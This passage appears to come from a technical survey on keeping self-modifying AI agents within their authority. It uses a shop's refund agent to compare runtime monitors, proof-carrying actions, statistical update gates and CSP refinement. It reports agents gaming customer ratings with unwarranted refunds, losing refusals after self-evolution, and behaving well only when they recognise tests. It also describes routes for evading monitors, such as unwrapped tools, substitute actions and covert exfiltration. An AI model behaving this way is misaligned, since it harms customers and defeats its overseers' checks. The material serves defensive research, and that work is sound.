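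For the transition envelope, Zhang and Zhang distinguish six kinds of change: to the agent's control state (its model, prompts, code and memory), its tools, its subagents, the phase of its task, the outside text it has come to rely on, and the enforcement mechanisms around it. The refund agent's shorter prompt is a change of control state. Its merged permission rules and higher approval threshold affect enforcement, so Zhang and Zhang would require those changes to go through an update path the agent does not control. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a similar division for policies, in which the owner's policy sets the maximum permissions and the agent's policy can only remove some of them.

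Their non-amplification theorem concerns the ceiling. However often the agent changes, every protected effect it has lies within some ceiling that the user issued. For a single admitted action, the argument is a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling.

The first inclusion holds only if the monitor's description of the agent covers everything the agent can do. Otherwise, a tool might do more than the request suggests. The second requires the monitor to apply its admission rule correctly and to justify each action by a single grant, so that two narrow grants cannot together permit something that neither allows. The third follows from the intersection, but for subagents it also requires that each receive no more authority than its parent has. The chain extends to the whole run if there is also complete mediation, meaning here that every protected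 effect comes from an action the monitor admitted, and if the agent cannot alter the monitor or its records.

### The refund agent gains a network tool

Suppose the agent installs a tool that checks courier companies' websites for returned parcels. Its grant covers looking up orders, paying refunds and writing to customers. If the monitor detects the new tool and the envelope does not list tool additions, the monitor suspends the grant until someone at the shop has reviewed the change. If the envelope does list them, the grant stays in force, but the tool is still blocked because courier websites are not under the ceiling. A shop that expected this need could have put two named couriers under the ceiling and left them inactive at first.

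The outcome is different if the harness reloads its tools without notifying the monitor. The agent could then configure its order look-up to also send every result, including customer data, to an outside server. The request would still read "look up this order", which the grant permits, so the monitor would allow it. The monitor would be applying its rule correctly, but to outdated information about the agent.

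Zhang and Zhang use a case like this, with a coding agent whose test runner secretly reports to a server, to prove that the assumption about the monitor's picture is necessary. Their other assumptions all hold in this case, including complete mediation, because the harmful action passes through the monitor, yet the number of forbidden effects can still grow without limit. They suggest that studies of real products should first check whether the enforcement software detects changes to the agent at all, which they have not yet measured themselves.

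### Rules about order and response

The approval constraint depends on what happened earlier in the run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a monitor built for rules of this kind. It expresses them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A rule that forbids refunds before an approval is

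(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund,

where U means "until" and G means "always". Either no refund happens until an approval has occurred, or no refund ever happens.

Such a rule is equivalent to a small automaton, a machine with a few states that reads one action at a time. It starts in a state that means "no approval yet". An approval moves it to a state in which refunds are acceptable, while a refund without approval moves it to a permanent failure state. Before each tool call, ContrAgent checks which state the call would lead to. If it would lead to failure, ContrAgent blocks the call, removes it from the record and sends the agent an explanation, for example that it must check the policy first. The check uses no language model. This simple rule would let one approval allow every later refund, so the shop would also need to match order numbers and amounts, which ContrAgent can test.

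Response rules require something to follow. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is

G(refund → F confirmation),

where F means "eventually". After a refund, the rule stays pending, because the agent might still send the confirmation. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything pending and records a failure if the agent does not act. A stricter rule can demand the confirmation as the very next action. ContrAgent then blocks everything else until the agent sends it, though it still cannot send the message on the agent's behalf.

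Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each task comes with a written procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks in each field.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Added time per task |
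|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

ContrAgent lowered task completion by one percentage point on average. The drop was larger in healthcare, where completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not retry after a block, although it could have. On tasks with ten or more rules, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of what the procedure permitted, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of it.

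In the test closest to self-modification, the model was replaced with a weaker one while the rules stayed the same. With the procedure in the prompt, correct blocking fell from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent's monitor, it stayed at 98%, but task completion fell from 90% to 68%.

SOPBench suits this method because its procedures are already structured as explicit conditions. But when Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models, the rules caught only about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that the rules did not cover, so a monitor could enforce every rule perfectly and still miss these violations.

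They also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. ContrAgent marked values that came from such text as untrusted, and blocked any action that targeted one of these values unless the task called for that target. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. For GPT-4o under the main attack, it fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer task. A classifier trained to detect attacks did slightly better, at 8.0%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 71.8% under ContrAgent. Because these were replays, they do not show what an agent would try after being blocked. In 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted it or changed what it wrote in its reply.

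### A proof with every action

A monitor of this kind needs rules that a program can evaluate immediately, and someone must work out beforehand which actions could lead to harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) leaves most of that reasoning to the agent. The operator states what must remain true and supplies a model of what each tool can do. The agent must attach a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

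For a tool with input i, let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call starting in state s might pass through state s′. Let C be the constraint. The agent must prove that

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′,

and it must do so for every permitted starting state s that fits what it can see. The proof therefore covers information hidden from the agent, as well as moments in the middle of the call. It must also show that the tool's model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise a call that the model does not cover would pass, because a statement about all outcomes is trivially true when there are none.

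Suppose the shop's limit of $500 per order includes bank fees, and its model of the payment tool allows fees of up to 3%. The agent can prove that a first refund of $480 stays within the limit, because the total is at most $494.40. A first refund of $490 could reach $504.70 with fees, so no proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call. The shop doesn't need to work out a separate limit for individual payments.

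This requires a proof for each action instead of each new version of the agent. The agent can rewrite its planning, or even the way it searches for proofs, while the Airlock's test stays the same. A version that becomes worse at finding proofs will complete fewer refunds, but it won't gain any power to break the constraint. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout execution for every agent, assuming that the proof checker is sound, the tool models cover everything the tools can do, and the Airlock starts and runs as specified. For example, if the tool models didn't account for a 5% charge by the bank, the shop could exceed its limit even if every proof were correct.

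The Airlock can also act without the agent. In a standard contract, it closes the task at a deadline and returns any money it holds, so an agent cannot tie up the money by doing nothing. For matters of judgement, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its recorded verdict as true. The shop could use one to decide whether a refusal was fair, although a customer might learn to word complaints to sway it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They have not yet tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough for real work.

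### Paths around the monitor

All these guarantees fail if the agent can act without passing through the monitor. *Metis* (2026), which describes another system for checking agents' tool calls, points out that an agent can often achieve the same effect through tools with different checks. For example, a limit on the payment tool alone would not stop the refund agent from issuing a gift card or a discount code instead. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* notes that hiding a tool from the agent does not help either, because the agent may still be able to call it.

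Many frameworks put the check in a wrapper around each tool, so an agent can bypass it through any tool that lacks a wrapper. Self-modification makes this more likely, since the agent may write new tools itself. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes that the operating system force all network traffic from tools through the check, whether or not they have wrappers. This prevents tools from bypassing the check when they use the network, but files and memory shared between programs need separate protection.

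A check at the operating-system level is harder to avoid, but it has less information about what the agent is doing. David and colleagues note that the core of the operating system can detect which computer an agent contacts, but encryption hides the kind of web request it makes. Encryption would also hide the amount of a refund. The shop could combine both levels, with a payment tool that reports each amount to the monitor and an operating-system rule that blocks every other route to the bank. David and colleagues likewise require any tool that an agent acquires later to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only exits lead through the monitor. The agent must also be unable to edit the monitor's policy or switch the monitor off.

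### The content of permitted messages

Even a monitor that records every event may not detect a violation in an event's content. The refund agent has permission to reply to customers. If a reply to one customer includes another customer's address, the monitor of David and colleagues records a message to a permitted recipient, with whatever labels the tool has declared. That record can be identical to the record of a run that leaks nothing. David and colleagues suggest adding a second layer that inspects the text for signs of abuse, but they claim no guarantee for it, because an attacker may find wording that gets through.

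A stronger reply is to track where information came from. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, built a runtime for self-modifying agents on the principle that an agent may change what it can ask for, but not what it may affect or where its information may flow. Data carries labels for its sensitivity and owner, and the runtime passes these on as the agent uses the data. Each recipient has a clearance that the agent cannot change. If the recipient isn't cleared for a message's labels, the runtime blocks the message or, in some cases, asks a person to release that one message. In Zhang's tests, the runtime let through no unauthorized effects and made no false denials, each out of 119 cases.

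Labels let the monitor protect a secret without interpreting the message, but they can also block harmless messages. If the refund agent looks up two customers' orders in the same process, a simple tracker would have to assume that every later message might contain both customers' data. The shop could avoid this by starting a separate process for each customer. Zhang does not claim that the runtime prevents outside text from misleading the agent, or that it can stop an authorized recipient from passing the data on.

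Moon and Varshney accept that honesty and similar properties of content are out of scope. They argue that the most serious failures, such as stolen data, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring, all require an action that crosses the boundary. That is a good reason to put a monitor around the payment tool, but the monitor wouldn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly tells that the refund period has expired, because the message is permitted and no money moves.

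The shop's limit on misdirected refunds is hard to enforce for a similar reason. A $300 refund can have a valid order number, an acceptable amount and a permitted recipient, and still go to the wrong one of two customers with the same name. Even if a new version of the agent made this mistake ten times as often as the old one, each refund could still pass every check.

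## The case for testing each new version statistically

A monitor cannot distinguish a misdirected refund from a correct one, but the shop can measure how often the agent makes this mistake. Before a change takes effect, the shop can run the new version on several thousand past requests for which staff know the right answer, and reject the change if the new version would have sent too much money to the wrong people. The test uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works for every kind of modification, including edits to the model's weights, and nobody has to explain why the agent makes mistakes.

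The best argument for testing is that most of what an agent does comes from a neural network whose behaviour nobody can specify in advance, which leaves little basis for a proof about everything it could write. A good version and a bad one usually differ in how often things go wrong, and trace sets do not record frequencies. Many definitions of fairness also depend on frequencies.

Measurement can also reveal failures that nobody thought to forbid. Someone who reads a hundred conversations with a new version may notice that it has started offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. Each of these refunds is under $500, has a valid order number and goes to the right person, so it meets the approval constraint and the monitor allows it.

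### Safety losses after self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed nearly this failure. They simulated a customer service agent that stored its past conversations along with the customers' ratings, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds and then became much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, between those two tests the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began using refunds to earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure how much less safe the agent became, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

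In a more controlled version, they wrote the stored experiences by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. No model did so without the stored experiences. Because these experiences encouraged the mistake, the figure shows how easily models make it, not how often they would in ordinary use.

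The study covers four routes of change, and the table gives one result for each.

| Part modified | What the agent did | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A computer-use agent trained itself on tasks chosen from its recent failures | Unsafe actions completed in risky situations | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent collected strategies over three rounds of software tasks | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
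| Tools | Agents built on eight models wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a riskier one | Second tasks handled unsafely | not measured | 65.5% |
| Workflow | An optimizer spent 20 rounds reorganising how a coding agent produces its answers | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its training, but did neither afterwards. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of these requests. This test had no earlier measurement to compare with, so it shows a high risk but not an increase.

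The workflow result is perhaps the best evidence for testing, because the new workflow looked harmless. A reviewer comparing it with the old one would have found no deleted safeguard. The new workflow generated three solutions and selected one, but the selection step favoured detailed solutions, and the most detailed answer to a request for malware tends to be the most harmful.

Measuring refusal rates also shows whether a fix works. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, it refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%.

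Later studies found similar losses. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by agents that had modified themselves, compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that had not. The benchmark searches for situations that produce failures, so the difference of about a third is more informative than either rate. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. Learning made the agent more useful in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. All 21 wrote unsafe skills into their libraries, and 15 later caused harm in a new session.

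*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that an agent behaved less safely as it retrieved more of its past experiences, although each one was benign. A reviewer who checked each memory separately would miss this decline. Ordinary performance figures can also fail to show a loss of safety. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), agents became more likely to obey instructions hidden in the documents they read, yet they still completed the user's task in at least 85% of conversations.

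### How many trials a constraint needs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new version reveals other customers' data in fewer than 1% of conversations. If the version does so with probability p, independently in each test conversation, the chance of n conversations without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A version that violates a constraint in at least 1% of trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent trials without a violation. If the shop sees no violations in about 300 such trials, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%.

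That may be acceptable for one change, but the risk accumulates. If the agent proposes 20 bad changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the shop can divide it equally, which leaves 0.25% for each change. It then needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0025,

which takes about 600 trials per change. The test of each change is twenty times stricter but only twice as long.

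If an agent keeps modifying itself, the shop can't divide the 5% by a fixed number of changes. It can instead give the k-th change an allowance of 5% divided by k(k + 1). These allowances start at 2.5% and 0.83%, and their sum never exceeds 5%, however many changes follow. The first change then needs about 370 clean trials, the twentieth about 900, and even the 1,085th, the number that Hope reached, only about 1,700.

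A strict error limit increases the number of trials needed much more than a long history of changes does. The shop allows fewer than 1 misdirected refund in 10,000, and showing this for a single change takes about 30,000 trials without an error. A version that errs once in 20,000 refunds, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of passing. The shop could reject fewer good versions by allowing a few errors in the test, but it would then need even more trials.

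### A gate with an error budget

A gate is a check that a proposed modification must pass before it takes effect. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof that a change helps with statistical evidence, and accept a small total probability of error. For the refund agent, their procedure would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes a change, and may first try it on practice requests.
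2. The gate freezes the new version, the current one, the scoring rule and the way it will draw test requests.
3. It numbers the attempt and reserves that attempt's share of the error budget before anyone sees a result.
4. It runs both versions on fresh requests. It installs the new version if the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise keeps the current one.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the attempt failed or someone interrupted it.

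The fifth step stops the agent from resubmitting the same weak change until it passes by chance. The agent must also be unable to edit the gate, the test requests or the record of spending.

The fourth step cannot use an ordinary significance test if the agent keeps checking the results. Such a test is valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance and the results are checked once. Suppose the agent runs 100 trials, checks the result, and runs another 100 whenever it is not yet significant. Each additional check raises the probability of a false positive. With a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, that probability reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and approaches 100% as the number of checks grows without limit.

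Wu and colleagues use a test that stays valid however often anyone looks. It works like a series of bets that the new version is better. Let Xᵢ be the new version's score on request i minus the current version's score. The gate starts with a stake of 1, bets a fraction λ of its money on each request, and after n requests has

Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂)…(1 + λXₙ).

If the new version is no better, no bet is favourable, so the expected stake never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter when the agent looks at the results and stops.

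Suppose a correct refund scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and λ is 0.25. The stake grows by a quarter when only the new version is right, shrinks by a quarter when only the current one is right, and otherwise stays the same. On the first attempt α is 2.5%, so the stake must reach 40, which takes 17 wins if there are no losses. On the tenth attempt the stake must reach 2,200, which takes 35 wins without a loss.

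Wu and colleagues prove that the gate keeps the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement within the total error budget. In 2,000 simulated histories of 40 proposals each, a rule that accepted any change with a better score on eight practice tasks made at least one such mistake in 76.5% of histories. The gate made none, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that tested every proposal at the 5% level, without a shared budget, also made no such mistakes in these simulations.

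The gate was also used on an image classifier that went through further rounds of training. In the first round, the new version alone was right on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the new version. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate kept the current version even though the new one had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on the practice images.

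*PACE* (2026) tests each proposed change with a similar series of bets. When the agent kept every change that scored better, 33% to 53% of the changes it kept were not real improvements. With the bets, it kept only the one real improvement.

### Fresh evidence

All these calculations assume that nobody has fitted the new version to the test. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had one language model repeatedly edit a prompt and kept each edit that scored better on a fixed set of ten questions per subject. When the editing model could see those questions, the final score overstated the true gain by 6.8 percentage points. When it could not, the score still overstated the gain by 4.6 points, because picking the best of many prompts on a small test favours those that scored well by chance. With 40 questions per subject, the overstatement was about one point. An operator who can't supply new questions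 for every change can reuse a set if the agent learns only whether each change passed, though the set still becomes less reliable as the gate accepts changes.

How much evidence is enough also depends on how freely the agent can change. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, describe a learner that sorts points into two classes with a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of degree 199 can match any classification of 200 points, so a perfect score on those points would be no evidence that the learner will classify the next one correctly. Similarly, a refund agent that keeps memorising exceptions could reproduce every decision in the shop's files without learning the refund policy.

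Wang and colleagues prove that a learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if a fixed bound limits the complexity of everything it could turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on independent data by a set margin and keeps the learner below a complexity cap that depends on how much data it has. The theorem concerns accurate prediction, so an agent could satisfy both conditions and still break the shop's privacy rule.

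### Changes that alter the agent's own surroundings

A refund agent that becomes more generous may attract more dubious claims. The requests in the test would then be easier than those the new version meets once customers hear about it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the method of Wu and colleagues and adds a correction for this. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks with matching random choices. It computes a cautious lower estimate of the gain, and then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' scores. It accepts the change if

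lower estimate of gain − ε × difference in scores ≥ −tolerance.

Here ε measures how strongly the agent's behaviour affects the tasks it will face. If the change fails this test, the gate returns "no solution found" and keeps the current version. The gate also widens its margin of error if the current version's results seem to be drifting.

Someone has to supply ε, which can be hard to estimate. A shop, for example, would struggle to estimate how quickly word of easy refunds spreads. Sengupta takes each statistical component from published work but does not prove that the combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals. The live coding experiments also omitted this gate because it took too long to run.

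### Limiting the share of bad changes

A gate with a very low allowed error rate may reject almost every change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates on question answering and programming, with 30 rounds of proposals in each run. One version of the gate by Wu and colleagues never accepted a change, and a second version accepted three across all runs.

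The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. Each accepted change lets the gate be more lenient with later ones, since one mistake among twenty accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. A language model also gives more of the budget to proposals it rates as promising, but the guarantee does not depend on its ratings. When the agent kept every change that scored better, 45.59% of those changes brought no improvement. With TRUST this fell to 2.78%, and the agent's final scores rose by 24.84 percentage points on average, more than with any other gate.

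The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set the permitted share of bad changes at 30% and counted a change as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 percentage points. Such a limit suits an operator who wants good performance over time, but not one who needs to enforce a rule against large refunds without approval, because a single bad change can lead the agent to break that rule thousands of times before anyone notices. Gao and colleagues leave keeping safety measures within set limits to future work.

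### A higher average and a broken constraint

The gates of Wu, Sengupta and Gao all give guarantees about an average score. Suppose the old refund agent handles 9,000 of 10,000 test requests correctly and never pays more than $500 without approval. A new version handles 9,500 correctly, but its 500 mistakes include 20 unapproved payments over $500. The average has risen from 90% to 95%, so with enough data each gate would accept the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses.

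To certify a constraint, the operator has to measure its violations separately and compare them with a limit. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes this in its acceptance rule. At least one target measure must improve by a meaningful margin, and no protected measure may worsen by more than a small tolerance, even by the cautious lower estimate of the change. If there are too few data to settle this, the change fails. The shop could make customer satisfaction the target and protect the privacy and error rates.

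Hamm and Zhang measured what happens without separate checks by letting a small language model edit a prompt for six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem, for 50 rounds per run. In 13 of 30 runs with gates based only on the average success rate, success on one kind of problem fell at some point to more than 20 percentage points below its starting level. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while success on geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits had repaired the damage by the end of each run, so a test of only the final version would have found nothing wrong. But a company that deployed every accepted version would have exposed its customers to the bad ones.

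### Small losses over many versions

A tolerance for each change can let small losses add up. Suppose the agent passes 99% of the shop's privacy tests, and the gate allows each version to score up to 0.5 percentage points lower than the last. After 20 changes the agent may pass only 89%, although every change stayed within the tolerance.

If each version may be "at most half a point worse" than the last, the losses can add up over many versions. Exact refinement avoids this because trace inclusion is transitive. Regulators of medical software face the same problem. Wu and colleagues point to earlier work by Jean Feng and others on "bio-creep", in which a product gradually gets worse when each update only has to be about as good as the one before.

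The remedy is to compare every version with the original. Let s₀ be the original's true pass rate, η the tolerance and e the largest error in any estimate. Hamm and Zhang prove that every accepted version then has a pass rate of at least

s₀ − η − 2e,

however many changes came before it. The error counts twice because the gate estimates both the original's rate and the new version's. If the gate compares each version only with the last, k changes can cost k × η even with perfect measurements. For a constraint with a written limit, the shop can also compare each version directly with that limit.

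In simulations where improvements in one area often harmed another, comparing each version with the last let some area fall more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. Comparing each version with the original reduced this to less than 1% of runs. The experiment with the language model was too short to show this difference, since each run accepted only about four changes. In that experiment, the more cautious approach led to a smaller gain: success rose by 37 percentage points when the agent compared versions with the original, and by 44 when it kept every edit that improved the average.

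The error e can easily exceed the tolerance. Measuring five pass rates for two versions to within half a percentage point takes about 120,000 trials per constraint under the worst-case formula that Hamm and Zhang use. Sharper methods need far fewer trials when the rates are close to 100%, but a few hundred are still too few to enforce a half-point tolerance.

### Harms too rare to show up in tests

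Showing that a version causes a harm less than once in a million conversations would take about three million trials in which the harm never occurs. Even moderately rare harms take many runs to detect. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% takes about 700 runs of each version.

Testers don't have to draw requests at random. Suppose refunds go to the wrong person only when two customers share a name, which happens in 1% of orders. A limit of 1 error in 10,000 refunds overall is then a limit of 1 in 100 among those orders, and about 300 trials on them without an error are enough. Random sampling would need 100 times as many trials, but testers can avoid it only if they know where the errors occur. If a new version also confuses customers who share an address, a test limited to shared names will miss those errors. For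 harms that are both rare and severe, such as a very large payment, a monitor protects better than any number of trials.

### Safeguards that matter only when conditions change

A test can also miss the loss of a safeguard because another one still works. In a study by So and colleagues, agents' instructions contained four overlapping rules against using someone else's login details. If one rule is enough to prevent misuse, deleting another has almost no measurable effect. In one experiment, a gate that checked for misuse before each change accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs. When a weaker language model took over with the same instructions, the rate was 57.5%.

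A larger test can make this worse. In another environment, one safeguard lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by 15 percentage points. A gate that required a statistically significant improvement kept all six agents protected when each test had 20 tasks. With 40 tasks, all six lost their protection because the larger test correctly detected that the agent completed more tasks without the safeguard.

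The refund agent's shorter prompt carries the same risk. The agent's current model may keep customers' orders private even without the specific instruction to do so, in which case the new version would pass every privacy test. But if the shop later switched to a cheaper model that needed the instruction, the agent could reveal customers' orders.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first makes the safety rules read-only. The second is a gate that removes each remaining safeguard in turn and accepts a change only if the agent stays safe every time. None of their agents ended unprotected with this gate, whereas five of six did with a gate that considered only task success. The researchers also recommend repeating the safety tests after any change of model. Most of their experiments deleted safeguards on purpose, so they show how gates respond to deletions, not how often agents propose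 them. In the first example, misuse stayed at or below 5% with two stronger replacement models.

### Agents that recognise tests

More trials do not help if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose a version reveals private data in 5% of real conversations but recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves well in those. Its violation rate in testing is then only 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. A version that recognised every test conversation would pass any number of trials.

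Even without any plan by the agent, a loop that keeps whatever passes the test will also keep changes that work only on the test. An outside tool can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues note that malicious code may stay dormant during initial testing and activate only when a particular input arrives.

The shop can make the test harder to recognise by replaying real requests with their original formatting and timing. But a replayed customer cannot react to what the new version writes, so the test becomes less realistic after the first reply. A more realistic test sends a small, random share of live requests to the new version while the monitor still blocks forbidden payments. The requests in the trial then look the same as ordinary work, and the shop can keep sampling after the change takes full effect in case the behaviour appears later. But errors in a live trial harm real customers.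 If the new version reveals private data in 1% of conversations, 300 live trials would expose the data of three customers on average.

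## Which kinds of constraint a refinement proof preserves

Whether one part can safely replace another depends on which properties matter. *CSP Refinement*, a chapter in the manual for the refinement checker FDR, gives the example of an engineer who can replace an aluminium rivet with a stronger iron one in a bridge, but perhaps not in an aircraft, where the extra weight matters. Trace inclusion compares only sequences of events, so it can miss a constraint that depends on anything else. Of the refund agent's five constraints, only the approval rule is certain to survive.

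That rule is a safety property, and a checker can test it without the old version. Murray's *On the Limits of Refinement-Testing for Model-Checking CSP* shows how to do this in CSP, a language for describing programs that interact through events. Let Σ be the set of all events and A the set of forbidden events, which here are unapproved refunds over $500. The process CHAOS(Σ − A) may perform any events outside A in any order. An agent refines this process exactly when none of its traces contains an event from A.

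### The stop request

The shop also requires the agent to obey every stop request. Suppose this means cancelling any payments still queued at the bank and reporting that it has halted. In CSP, the process STOP does nothing. Its only trace is the empty one, which every process has, so STOP is a trace refinement of every process. An agent that froze on starting would therefore count as a valid replacement, although it would never cancel a payment.

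A proof that compares complete traces instead of finite ones catches an agent that receives a stop request and then stays silent forever, but it still doesn't show whether the agent will accept the request in the first place. *Specification of communicating processes* (Lowe, 2008) describes two vending machines. After taking a coin, one lets the customer choose between tea and coffee, while the other picks a drink itself and offers only that one. Both machines can produce the same sequences of coins and drinks, but a customer who wants tea may not get it from the second.

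In the same way, a new refund agent might decide at each step whether to listen for a stop request. It has the same traces as an agent that always listens, because it could still accept a request at any point. In CSP, an event happens only if both sides take part, so a request that the agent ignores does not appear in the trace. The agent therefore obeys every stop request in its traces, even if it ignores others.

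Failures refinement catches this by also comparing what the versions can refuse. A failure is a pair (s, X), meaning that after the trace s the process can reach a state in which it refuses every event in X. The new version must satisfy

failures(new) ⊆ failures(old).

If the old agent never refuses a stop request, none of its failures has "stop" in the refusal set X. A new agent that sometimes refuses stop requests has such a failure, so it does not pass the check. The frozen agent does not pass either, because it refuses everything.

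CSP counts a refusal only once a process has finished its internal activity. An agent that rereads its own memory in an endless loop never reaches that point, so it can ignore every request without a recorded refusal. Failures-divergences refinement therefore adds a condition on divergences, the traces after which a process may loop internally forever:

divergences(new) ⊆ divergences(old).

If the old agent never gets stuck in such a loop, the new one can't either.

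Some rules need a still richer record. Suppose the agent must accept a stop request either immediately or after its next action. Lowe shows that failures cannot express a rule of this form, because each failure records refusals only at the end of a trace. No single failure can show that the agent refused both at the start and one action later, so an agent that refuses both times would pass. Refusal traces can show this because they record what the process refuses before every event, and FDR can compare those as well.

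Failures-divergences refinement can also check that something eventually happens, such as a confirmation to the customer. The checker hides all other events, so an endless run without a confirmation becomes an endless internal loop. However, Murray proves that this approach cannot express some constraints that depend on fairness. An example might be that the agent eventually handles every request, provided no task that is ready to run waits forever. None of the standard CSP relations that suit FDR can express such constraints, so they need other methods of proof.

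The computation these checks need also depends on whether the new version must refine the old version or a written rule. According to Murray, it grows in proportion to the number of states in the new version but, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of states in the old version or rule being refined. A short written rule has few states, while the complete old version may have very many. *CSP Refinement* reports that this worst case is rare in practice.

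### Privacy and the refinement paradox

Checking that messages reveal nothing about other customers means comparing several runs, so no set of permitted traces can express the privacy constraint. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, represent it as a set of permitted trace sets, which they call a hyperproperty. Agent A satisfies a hyperproperty H when

T(A) ∈ H.

The proof that refinement preserves constraints relied on each constraint being a set of traces, and it fails for some hyperproperties. Suppose every reply to a customer ends in a reference digit, which the old agent may set to 0 or 1. The agent also stores a secret bit h, which is 1 if the shop suspects a certain other customer of fraud. To avoid calling the random number generator, a patch reuses a bit already in memory, which happens to be h.

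| Secret h | Digits the old version can send | Digits the new version can send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The old version could have produced every run of the new version, so the patch is a valid refinement. But a customer who knows the new version's code and sees it output 0 learns that h is 0, which a 0 from the old version would not reveal. Clarkson and Schneider use almost the same example, in which a programmer takes a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit and refines it to always output the secret bit.

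Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* calls this the refinement paradox and cites a 1988 paper by J. Jacob on security specifications. (Guttman's *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example* points out that Jacob did not use the name.) The paradox arises because an open choice can either leave the programmer free to pick any option or keep an observer uncertain. Ordinary refinement assumes the first purpose, but privacy can depend on the second.

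Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of traces satisfies it, every subset of that set does too. Generalized noninterference, a standard definition of privacy, is not subset-closed. It requires that for any two runs t₁ and t₂, the system also has a run with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. The patched agent has a run with h = 0 and digit 0 and another with h = 1 and digit 1, so generalized noninterference also requires a run with h = 0 and digit 1, which the patch removed.

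Observational determinism is a stricter definition, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. It is subset-closed because removing runs cannot create a pair that disagrees, so refinement preserves it. The old refund agent would not have satisfied this definition, because its digit could vary. A checker can verify constraints on pairs of runs by running two copies of the program side by side and proving an ordinary safety property of the pair.

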